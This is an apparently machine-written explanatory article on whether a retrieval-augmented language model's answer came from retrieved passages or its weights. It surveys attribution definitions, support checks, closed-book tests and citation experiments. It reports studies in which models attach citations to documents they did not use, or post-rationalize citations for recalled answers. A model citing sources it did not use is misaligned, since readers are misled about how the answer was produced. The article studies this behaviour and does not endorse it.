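# How to tell whether a language model's answer came from retrieved documents or from its weights

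## What does it mean for an answer to come from the documents or from the weights?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The network computes these probabilities using internal numbers called weights, or parameters. Training on a very large body of text sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Training also stores a good deal of factual information in the weights. If a model is asked for the capital of France and given nothing else, it will put most of its probability on "Paris". Researchers call whatever a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge, or memory. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it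 can produce the fact from its weights.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second source. Before the model answers, a search component finds passages relevant to the question and places them beside it in the model's input, as the retrieved context. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, to a search component with an index of 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. The paper calls BART's weights the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. People can read and replace the index, which they cannot easily do with the weights.

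A model can be given documents and still answer from its weights. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions from real users, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the correct answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. Some of those answers presumably came from BART's weights. Others may have drawn on clues in the documents, since a passage can point towards an answer without containing it.

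When the answer does appear in a document, it is even harder to tell from the output where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", replies "Berlin", and cites a document that contains the fact. The system may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited a document that happened to agree, and the text and citation would be the same in both cases.

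A model asked for the source of its answer could give a sensible reply without any record of how the answer arose. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model that answers "Paris" names the context as its source when the document supports the answer, and its own knowledge when the document is irrelevant. One hypothesis the paper examines is that the model produces such replies by comparing the finished answer with what the weights contain.

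### Support and cause

"Attribution" has two meanings, which causes some of the confusion in this field. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement. The test for support may require the statement to quote the source verbatim, paraphrase it or follow logically from it. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

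Contributive attribution identifies the source that caused the model to produce a statement. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training documents, by comparing the actual model with one trained without the document in question. In an appendix, they extend the idea to material in the input, by comparing the model's output with what it would have produced without that material. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, built a method on this second comparison. They describe a case where contributive and corroborative attribution differ, in which a model misreads a passage and writes something false. No source corroborates the statement, but the misread passage is its contributive source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ask the contributive question in its most general form, which is whether the context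 or the weights dominated.

An answer came from a source if the model would have answered differently had the source been absent or different. Deleting a passage tests whether the model needed it to give the answer, while rewriting it tests whether the passage could control the answer, and the two tests can disagree. A model that has the capital of Australia stored in its weights will still answer "Canberra" if someone deletes the passage, but it might answer "Sydney" if someone rewrites the passage to name Sydney.

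It is also easier to test what a passage contributed than what the weights did. An experimenter can delete a passage and run the model again, but deleting a fact from the weights would in principle mean training a second model without any of the documents that taught the fact. Worledge and colleagues consider retraining a large model for this purpose too expensive to be practical, and they doubt that any single training document has a noticeable influence. Most evidence about the contribution of the weights is therefore indirect. The most common form is the closed-book test, in which an experimenter asks the question without supplying any passages.

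A causal test also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source leads it to write "3,475,000 meters", the claim has not changed. If it writes "At least 3,000 kilometers", Worledge and colleagues would count the source as contributive, because the new output no longer implies the old one. Other methods instead measure how much removing the source lowers the probability of the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write this probability as p(R | C, Q), where R is the response, C the context and Q the question. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in R, each computed given the tokens before it. If "Canberra" were two tokens with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.98, the probability of the whole word would be about 0.90.

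### Grounded, memory-derived and mixed answers

An answer is grounded if the model produced it because of the retrieved passages. It is memory-derived if the model produced it from its weights, whatever the passages contain. It is mixed if both sources contributed.

None of these labels shows whether an answer is correct. A grounded answer can repeat an error in a document or rest on a misreading, and a memory-derived answer can be correct. Grounding is also a weaker condition than faithful citation as Wallat and colleagues define it, which requires that the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A misread passage has a causal effect on the answer but does not support it.

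Mixed answers come in three forms, and a method that handles one of them may fail on the others.

In the simplest case, different statements in an answer come from different sources. A system might copy a novel's publication date from a passage and add the author's birthplace from memory. It therefore makes sense to label each statement separately, and Worledge and colleagues define attribution over a chosen stretch of the output for a similar reason. But the source can also change within a phrase. In one version of Lewis and colleagues' system, every token could draw on a different document, and the researchers could see how much weight each document carried at each token. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* carried high weight at the word "Sun". After the first token of the title, the documents carried similar weight, which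 suggests that no particular document mattered any longer. The researchers then gave BART, without any documents, a sentence that broke off after "The Sun", and it completed the title. This is good evidence that the model's weights could finish the phrase. It is a plausible inference that they also did so when the documents were present.

An answer is overdetermined when either source alone would have been enough to produce it. This happens in agreement cases, where the passage and the model's memory give the same answer. Both sources may have contributed to the output, in which case "mixed" is the right label. Or the model may have only copied or only recalled, and the other source did not contribute. Removing either source leaves the answer unchanged, so the usual causal question, whether the answer would have been different without that source, gets a "no" for both.

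The remaining kind of answer needs both the documents and the weights. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an invented character called Z-man. The only information in the passage is that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet on which he was born. The model has to supply from its weights the fact that the earth is spherical. It could not answer correctly without both the passage and that fact, so a large effect from removing the passage does not show that the answer came from the passage alone.

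Models may be rather bad at combining a fact from memory with one from the input. Cheng and colleagues first checked that each model could produce one of the necessary facts from memory, then put only the other fact in the input and offered "unknown" as a possible answer. On their science questions, Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, chose "unknown" 62.7% of the time when given the passage with the other fact, 23.9% with no passage, and under 0.1% with both facts in the input. OpenAI's o1, however, chose "unknown" less often with the passage than without it, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results do show that a model can know a fact without using it in a particular answer.

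### Four invented answers

The answers and probabilities below are invented. Each row gives an answer's probability with and without the passage in the input.

| | Question and answer | Content of the passage | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A question about an obscure fact, which the model answers correctly | The fact itself | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B | "What is the capital of Australia?" "Canberra" | The fact itself | 0.98 | 0.90 |
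| C | "What is the capital of Australia?" "Canberra" | Nothing relevant | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| D | "In which city was the ceremony held?" "Canberra" | The ceremony took place "in the capital of Australia" | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Answer A is clearly grounded, because the model had almost no chance of producing it without the passage. Answer C is about as clearly memory-derived, since the passage has no bearing on the question. The small rise from 0.90 to 0.93 shows that any change to the input can move the probabilities a little, even one that carries no information about the answer.

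In answer D, the model must supply the word "Canberra" from memory, as with Z-man, because the word is nowhere in the passage. D's figures still resemble A's, with the passage raising the answer's probability from 0.05 to almost 1. The probability is low without the passage because the question gives no clue about which ceremony it means, not because the model doesn't know Australia's capital.

Answer B is hard to attribute because it is overdetermined. It already had most of its probability without the passage, so the model did not need the passage to produce it. But the passage states the answer plainly, so it would very likely have been enough for a model that had never learned the fact. The two figures are therefore compatible with copying, recall or a mix of both.

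In the terms used by Cheng and colleagues, the passage is supportive in B, irrelevant in C and complementary in D. They also define a conflicting relation, in which the passage and the memory give different answers, as when a passage gives Sydney as the capital. These terms classify the content of the two sources but not what the model did with them, which is the whole difficulty in B.

### Four things a method may measure

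Methods for tracing an answer's origin measure different things, and many apparent disagreements between them come from mistaking one measurement for another. A method can test whether the retrieved passage supports the answer, whether the model can produce the answer without the passage, or whether the passage changes the output. It can also test whether the computation that produced the answer drew on the passage's tokens or on associations in the weights.

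| | Does the passage support the answer? | Does the model know the answer? | Does the passage change the output? | Which route did the model use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Greatly | The passage |
| B | Yes | Yes | Barely | Not settled by the other three |
| C | No | Yes | Barely | The weights |
| D | Only with outside knowledge | No, though it knows the capital | Greatly | Both |

Support is a relation between two texts, and a person can judge it without access to the model. Judges may still disagree about whether D is supported, because the passage implies "Canberra" only to a reader who already knows the capital of Australia. Worledge and colleagues note that human judges and automatic checkers are both meant to ignore such background information, but that in practice they may bring different amounts of it to the text.

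Whether a model knows an answer depends only on the model and the question. B and C have the same question, and the closed-book test leaves out the passage, so it gives the same result for both, even though one passage contains the answer and the other is useless.

The passage's effect on the output is the criterion that comes closest to the causal question, and it groups A with D and B with C. It gives the desired result for A and C. For D, it shows that the passage was needed but not that the weights were needed too. For B, a small effect is uninformative, because the answer could survive the loss of the passage whether the model copied it or recalled it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their account of faithful citation. They argue that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, either the statement or the process behind it should change, for instance because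 the model falls back on memory. Someone who looks only at the text can't detect a change of process that leaves the output the same.

The internal route a model took to an answer is what we would most like to know and is the hardest to observe. Researchers can compare a model's internal activity under different conditions, but a difference between conditions doesn't by itself show which route produced a particular answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which compares how a model processes documents from its training data and documents it has never seen, states this limit explicitly. A model may read a familiar document from the input even though it could have recalled the content, and an unfamiliar document may resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall.

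Many experimenters have avoided the problem by using passages that contradict the model's memory, so that the answer shows which source the model followed. Brink and colleagues object that this confuses where an answer came from with how the model chooses between conflicting sources. The objection seems right for B, where the sources agree. A model that follows a passage that names Sydney may still answer from memory when the passage names Canberra.

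### Why the label matters

One practical reason to know an answer's source is that facts change. Lewis and colleagues took 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. On these questions, the answers mostly followed the documents. Some of the 12% may have come from the weights, although a 2018 article can also mention a previous office-holder.

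An answer that comes from the model's weights does not change when the indexed documents change. Suppose a company changes its refund policy and replaces the page in its document store. If its chatbot was using the retrieved page, its answer changes the same day, but if it was relying on an old copy of the page from its training data, its answer stays the same. Nobody would have noticed the difference before the policy changed, because the two sources agreed until then.

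Brink and colleagues open with a dispute in which Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot told a customer about a bereavement refund that the airline did not offer. They argue that knowing the source of the claim would have let the airline check it against official policy. They do not establish whether the claim came from a retrieved document or from the weights, and the right fix depends on which it was. If the model misread a page, the airline could rewrite the page or improve how the model reads it. If the false claim came from the weights, better documents would help only if the model used them. In their experiments, answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but answering from the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

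Citations make readers more likely to guess wrong about where an answer came from, because readers take the marker after a sentence to show its source. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added four words of the model's answer to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary and ran the question again, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the summary, although the article was still in the input. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of cited sentences moved in this way. This finding is about the citations, and the answer itself may well have come from the article both times.

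When a model answers from memory, a correct citation is more deceptive than an incorrect one. A reader who follows it finds the statement confirmed and concludes that the system read the page. Wallat and colleagues call this misplaced trust. The reader will bring the same trust to the next question, where the page and the model's memory may differ.

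## Does a supporting passage or a citation show that the model used it?

According to Wallat and colleagues, most evaluations of cited answers test whether the cited document supports the statement beside the citation. This test compares only the two texts, so its result does not depend on how the model arrived at the answer.

### How a support check works

The first step is to split the answer into separate claims, because a passage may support only part of a sentence. For example, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, split a sentence about Mariah Carey's birth into one claim about the date and another about the place. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split Wikipedia articles this way. When they checked 1,000 of the claims by hand, they found 12 that still contained more than one fact or had changed in meaning.

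A claim also has to make sense on its own. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a system names the emperor penguin as the biggest penguin and attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". A checker given only that word would have nothing to verify, because the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

The next step is to pair each claim with a passage and score how well the passage supports it. One option is a natural-language-inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It typically returns a score, and the experimenter chooses a threshold above which the claim counts as supported. The other option is a judge model, a general language model that is given the claim, the passage, and a question about them. For example, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) asked both a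 judge model and human evaluators, "Does the citation support the claim that is being cited?"

Evaluators usually combine the results into two figures. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a correct citation. Precision alone can make an answer look better supported than it is. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model attached five citations to the word "novel" and the title, but none to "three months", the information the user had asked for.

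### Support without use, and use without support

Answer B in the earlier examples, "Canberra", came with a passage that stated the fact. A support check would give it a near-perfect score whether the model copied the word or recalled it, because the claim and the passage are the same in both cases.

In a design called generate-then-retrieve, the model writes its answer with no documents in the input, and a search component then looks for documents that support it. These documents cannot have contributed to the answer, even if they support every claim in it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They say the same of citations in systems where the model sees retrieved passages but a separate search supplies them. In those systems, the answer may well be based on retrieved passages, but possibly not on the document cited.

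B is not unusual either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* points out that the collections systems retrieve documents from often overlap with the models' training data. The more they overlap, the more often a retrieved passage will support something the model could have recalled.

The opposite error occurs when a model uses a passage and gets it wrong. One of the 12 faulty claims that Tao and colleagues found came from a sentence saying that Denmark, on the losing side of the Napoleonic wars, lost Norway to Sweden. GPT-4o turned this into the claim that Norway was on the losing side. It most likely attached "on the losing side" to the wrong country. A support check would reject the claim, and someone who took the rejection as a sign of recall from its weights would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the sentence.

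A check can therefore fail because the model misread the passage, recalled something the passage does not contain, combined the passage with a fact from memory, or made something up. A failed check also does not show that the claim is false. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticize existing methods for often confusing whether a statement is true with whether the retrieved evidence supports it (*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

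### Citations that follow the words

A citation seems like better evidence than a match between answer and passage, because the model produced it. Wallat and colleagues tested how reliable this evidence is. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the answer and had a causal effect on it. If citations are faithful in this sense, adding an irrelevant document to the input should not change them as long as the answer stays the same.

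The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, usually about four tokens long, added it to the end of a document that gave no evidence for the claim, and ran the question again.

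In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing two documents. The researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

| Document that received the words | Altered inputs | Runs in which the statement reappeared | Runs in which the model cited the altered document for it |
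|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the original statement did not reappear, because those runs had no citation to compare. The 273 citations amount to 39% of all 702 relevant but uncited documents. In the paper's abstract, the finding appears as "up to 57%" of citations lacking faithfulness, but this figure is the rate at which a deliberate manipulation led the model to cite a document. The share of unfaithful citations in the model's ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

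The added words may have turned the documents into real evidence, which would make citing them reasonable. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested this in the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* by rerunning the questions with only some of the documents. The model reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases when it had only the altered document, and in 30% to 43% when it had documents it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a figure near zero for the altered documents and a higher one for the cited documents. They suggest that the model may sometimes have answered from memory or taken the added words as a hint. They did not report a run with no documents, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

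The experiment shows that Command R+ would often cite a document because it contained the right words, but it is much weaker evidence of where the answers came from. The model may have read Carl Weathers's name in one of the two documents it first cited and then added the Nixon passage because the name was there too. Or it may have recalled the name from memory and then looked for documents that fit, citing all three passages. Wallat and colleagues call this second process post-rationalization, but the test does not distinguish it from the first.

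The citations in the experiment are also easier to detect than some others. The Nixon passage does not support the claim about *Rocky*, so a competent support check would reject the citation, but it would accept one from a model that recalled "Berlin" from its weights and then cited a page that agrees. If word matching can produce a wrong citation, it can presumably produce a right one too, but this experiment cannot show how often that happens. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises a similar concern about shallow cues, such as entity names that appear in both the question and the document, and argues that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model.

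### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that named Heath Ledger as the Joker, and added a control without the planted words. For relevant but uncited documents, the control is the original input, so the citation rate is zero by construction. For random documents, they ran the control on the model and three others trained from it, which cited the out-of-place passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs. The planted words therefore caused nearly all the changes.

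On Natural Questions, the Qwen model cited the altered document for 14.0% of claims when the document was relevant and 10.8% when it was random. The corresponding rates for Command R+ were 57% and 12%. The citation format may explain part of the gap for relevant documents. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another, whereas Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered document had to replace the original. The two studies also used different models and different rules for choosing words and counting citations. On a set of questions answered from general web text, the Qwen model's rate fell to 2.9%, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

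The control mattered most for documents that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited these documents 100% of the time without the planted words, because they had been selected for having been cited, and 79% to 90% of the time with them. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the selected statement, so citations elsewhere in the answer do not account for their 55%, but they had no control to show how much of it the added words caused.

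Rewarding a model for correct answers did not appear to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was right. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The study could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but not one of two or three.

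Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading of their results. They had told the model to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim once they had been planted there. By citing it, the model may have been following those instructions, though clumsily. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

### Labelling sentences by their match with the passages

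Tao and colleagues used support scores to estimate how much of an answer comes from the supplied text and how much from the model's weights. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 single-fact sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its topic. They then split each answer into claims and used INFUSE, a method based on natural-language inference, to score from 0 to 1 how well the sentences supported each claim. They classed a claim as "contextual" if it scored above 0.5 and as "parametric" if the sentences did not support it.

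In the paper's example, the input describes the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner with two engines and two columns of seats. GPT-4o repeats these facts and adds that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. The claim about the engines is labeled contextual, and the claim about the passengers is labeled parametric.

Three annotators chose the threshold after reviewing claims with ambiguous scores. About 10% of claims had ambiguous scores, and excluding all claims between 0.3 and 0.7 did not change the overall pattern. Averaged over the nine models, 56% of claims were contextual and the rest parametric when the input had 10 sentences. The contextual share was 67% with 30, 40 or 50 sentences. Most models were close to this average with 50 sentences, but Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was at 49%. In a smaller test, an instruction to use only the provided context nearly eliminated parametric claims.

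These figures measure whether the passages support the claims. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models train on it, and they wanted passages that agreed with the models' memory. To check this, they had models describe topics without any passages and compared the results with the longest inputs. They used sentence similarity, which converts each text into a vector and measures how close the vectors are, and found high overlap on the five topics they show. So a model might have produced many of the "contextual" claims without the passages.

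A better similarity measure would not solve this problem, because a model that recalls that the Boeing 717 has two engines will write a sentence that matches the passage as closely as a copied one would. Similarity is also a looser test than entailment, since two sentences can have almost the same wording but give different dates for the same event. Tao and colleagues tried several word-overlap measures in place of INFUSE and found similar patterns. This suggests that the shares do not depend much on the scoring method, but it does not mean that any of the methods shows where an answer came from.

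The "parametric" label is no more reliable. A claim would also score below 0.5 if the model had misread the passages or invented it with no basis in either source. The researchers checked the claims labelled parametric against Wikipedia and found that accuracy generally rose as the input grew. But accuracy doesn't establish where a claim came from, because the model may have inferred a true claim from the passages or accurately recalled a false one from an inaccurate training document.

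The study has better evidence that the models used their input. They generally wrote longer answers when given more sentences, and GPT-4o drew disproportionately on the first quarter of the sentences when given 25 or more. Recall alone would not produce these patterns. The answers also tended to follow the order of the input, but this is weaker evidence because the sentences were in the same order as in the Wikipedia article, and the models may have learned that order in training. All of these patterns were found across many answers, so they cannot show where a single sentence came from.

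### What models report about their own sources

Another approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* examined what determines the reply in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to name either the document or its own knowledge as the source. Between the answer and the question about its source, the researchers altered the key-value cache, which holds the vectors a model stores for tokens it has already processed and uses to produce new ones.

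The researchers first tested whether the models reread the document before reporting their source. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" would normally name the document as its source. After the model answered, the researchers removed the document's vectors or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence. The report never changed in any of the four models. The models could quote the replacement sentence, so they had access to it.

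The researchers then paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every time, the model's report of its source matched the run the vectors came from. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" with an irrelevant document named that document as its source after the copying. The document, the answer and the weights were all unchanged, which also counts against the idea that the model only compares its finished answer with what its weights contain.

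In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting a particular pattern in these vectors at a fixed strength reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. So when a user asks for the source, the model's report depends on something it computed while answering and isn't just a guess made afterwards from the visible text.

The reports may still be inaccurate. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected report, usually more than 90% of them. When the document said that Paris is the capital of France, they expected the report "context" only because the document contained the answer. A model that recalled "Paris" without using the document and then reported "context" would still have given the expected report. The stored vectors may record that supporting evidence was available, that the model used it, or both, and the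 researchers say their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how well six models could identify the source of items in a conversation. This ability is related, but it has more to do with the history of the conversation than with whether an answer came from a document or the weights. Accuracy was close to perfect in single trials, but it changed when the test was delayed, and corrective feedback made the models' confidence and accuracy diverge. A model that identifies sources well right after answering may therefore do worse later in a long conversation.

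Wallat and colleagues propose that a system should either leave recalled statements uncited or list "model memory" as their source. An accurate label would help readers, but at present it would rest on the same kind of self-report as a citation, and nobody could confirm it from the answer's text.

### What support checks are good for

Support checks are still useful, because many readers do not need to know how the model produced an answer. A customer who wants to know whether an airline offers a refund can check the answer against the airline's policy page, even if the model never used that page. If the page does not support the answer, the customer should not rely on it, whether the model misread the page or drew on an old version from its weights.

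Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation can be faithful only if the cited passage supports the claim. Checking for support is therefore an easy way to identify some unfaithful citations, but it can't confirm that a citation is faithful.

Even when a citation checks out, its usefulness to the reader depends on how precisely it points to the evidence. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* found that models reliably identified the relevant documents but were much worse at picking out the exact passage that supported the claim. This hardly matters with a short policy page, but with a long report the reader may have to do most of the searching.

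Wallat and colleagues argue that a simple check of this kind may not be enough in law and medicine, where documents are complex, and that users should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. I would limit that argument to cases where the support is hard to judge. If a reliable medical guideline clearly states a dose, it is good evidence for the dose whether or not the model read it. A reader who cannot interpret an ambiguous guideline has more reason to care whether the model used the text or only cited it for an answer it already had.

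## What does it show if the model can answer without the documents?

A support check cannot show whether a model could have recalled its answer, but a closed-book test often can.

### How the test works

The experimenter gives the model the question without the documents, usually with an instruction to reply briefly. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a careful experimenter asks it several times. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected eight answers per question from each of 13 models. They set the temperature to 1, so each model sampled tokens with exactly the probabilities it had computed.

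The next step is to grade the answers. Calderon and colleagues had another language model compare each one with a reference answer. The grader set aside refusals and answers that were correct but more or less specific than the reference. The score for a question was then

g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The model passed if g was above 0.5.

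Many studies use a simpler version. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) compared a small model's closed-book answers to 1,386 questions with lists of accepted names, and classed 1,131 questions as unknown to the model and 175 as correctly answered. The paper calls this result "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". Questions with several correct answers need a finer scale. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), recall is complete if the model gives every reference answer, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or adds an incorrect one.

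Other researchers use a topic's popularity to estimate whether a model can answer without the documents, instead of testing the model. Brink and colleagues use knowledge tests to build AttriWiki, a dataset for training classifiers to recognize an answer's source.

### Comparing answers with and without passages

The closed-book result is most useful next to the result for the same question with the passages in place.

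| | Correct with passages | Incorrect with passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without passages** | Memory was available. The model may have recalled the answer, read it, or both. | Memory was available, but the model gave a different answer. The passages probably interfered. |
| **Incorrect without passages** | The passages probably helped. The model may have read the answer, or the passages may have prompted it to recall the answer. | Neither condition produced a correct answer. The error may come from either source. |

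The two earlier answers that named Canberra as Australia's capital, B and C, both belong in the top left cell. Passing the test shows that the model had the answer in memory, but not that it used its memory when it had the passage.

Models often don't use a fact they have in memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) selected questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly without passages. On three sets of these questions, the model was still correct 86% to 94% of the time with accurate passages, but only 20% to 32% with passages that contradicted the truth. The contradictory passages evidently influenced the answers strongly. The accurate passages may have influenced them just as much, but the scores can't show this because those passages supported the answers the model already had.

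Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy to 84% on pharmacy exam questions that the model had answered correctly without them. Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, which almost any change to the input could undo.

### Correct answers that graders reject

A model can fail a closed-book test because of how the experimenter compares its answer with the reference. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "August 13, 1896" when the reference is "13 August 1896". A test that looks for the exact string marks this as wrong. It can also accept a wrong answer that contains the right words. One model was asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere and replied with a plot summary that mentioned "the Rings of Power", which was enough to match the reference title.

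El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove this problem by restricting what a model can write. For a question about the teams Lionel Messi has played for, their method looks up the official name of every team that anyone in a knowledge base has played for. The model can choose only tokens that continue one of these names, so its answer can match the reference exactly. The method does not change the model's weights or add the list to its input.

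The method was tested on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions built from the YAGO knowledge base. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that the model gives. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 was 32.3% when it wrote freely and 46.0% under the restriction.

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate how much knowledge models contain. They are probably right, but part of the gain has another explanation. When they let the model choose from about 3.6 million entities instead of a list suited to the question, it scored only 35.8%. Official names alone therefore account for 3.5 points of the 13.7-point gain, and the other 10.2 points came from the shorter list, which rules out many wrong answers. In one of their examples, a model gave Punjabi as the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni* when it wrote freely,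 but correctly gave Hindi under the restriction. The restriction therefore changed the answer itself as well as the wording. The list did not make the questions trivial, though, since always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 5.1%.

A retrieved passage can have a similar effect by supplying a few candidate answers. A model that fails the closed-book test may still be able to recognize the right answer among the names in a passage, even if the passage doesn't identify it.

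### Facts that the question does not bring out

The wording of a question also affects the result. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring each option in a multiple-choice test by the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability, on the reasoning that a model knows a fact if it can identify it in at least one reasonable wording. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard. They asked about each fact in two directions, with two phrasings for each, and required the model to answer all four questions correctly. A model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

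An experimenter who wants to rule out memory should ask the question without the documents in many phrasings and treat even one correct answer as a warning. To find out whether memory could have supplied a particular answer, though, the experimenter should keep the user's original wording, since the model may answer correctly from memory only when the question is phrased differently.

A test that counts refusals as failures can also miss answers that the model has in its weights. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, without documents, declined to answer every question in FreshQA, a dataset about facts that change over time. When given passages that still did not contain enough information, it answered 41% of the questions correctly. It very likely had some of those answers in its weights and had declined to give them because they might be out of date.

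The passages may also have helped the model remember. Calderon and colleagues tested this by giving models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer would appear, using facts that a reader could not easily guess from that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without step-by-step reasoning, they failed a stricter test, with four separate questions for each fact, on 25% to 33% of the facts. The stricter standard explains some of the gap, but the surrounding text clearly made recall easier.

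This complicates the bottom left cell of the table. When a model is wrong without a passage and right with one, the passage may have cued an answer the model learned in training. In that case, the passage affected the answer, but the fact came from the weights, so the answer's source is mixed.

Asking many more times does not solve the problem. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates and ranked them with a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. This is weak evidence that the model could have given the answer from memory in normal use, but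 it shows that a thousand failures don't prove the weights contain nothing about the fact.

### From a verdict to a distribution

A model can also answer correctly without the documents by guessing. If it answers "the United States" whenever someone asks for a person's citizenship, it will often be right even if its weights hold no information about that person. Repeating the question does not expose this guessing, because the model may give the same answer every time. These answers come from the weights, but from a general tendency rather than the specific fact.

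Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, try to separate knowledge from random guessing by looking at the whole distribution of answers. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each question, collected 100 answers in total, and applied four statistical tests in order. The first checks whether most of the answers are invalid, such as refusals. The second checks whether the valid answers are spread evenly over the options, as they would be if the model were guessing at random. The third looks for a group of options that the model prefers to the rest, and the fourth checks whether one of the remaining two options is clearly ahead.

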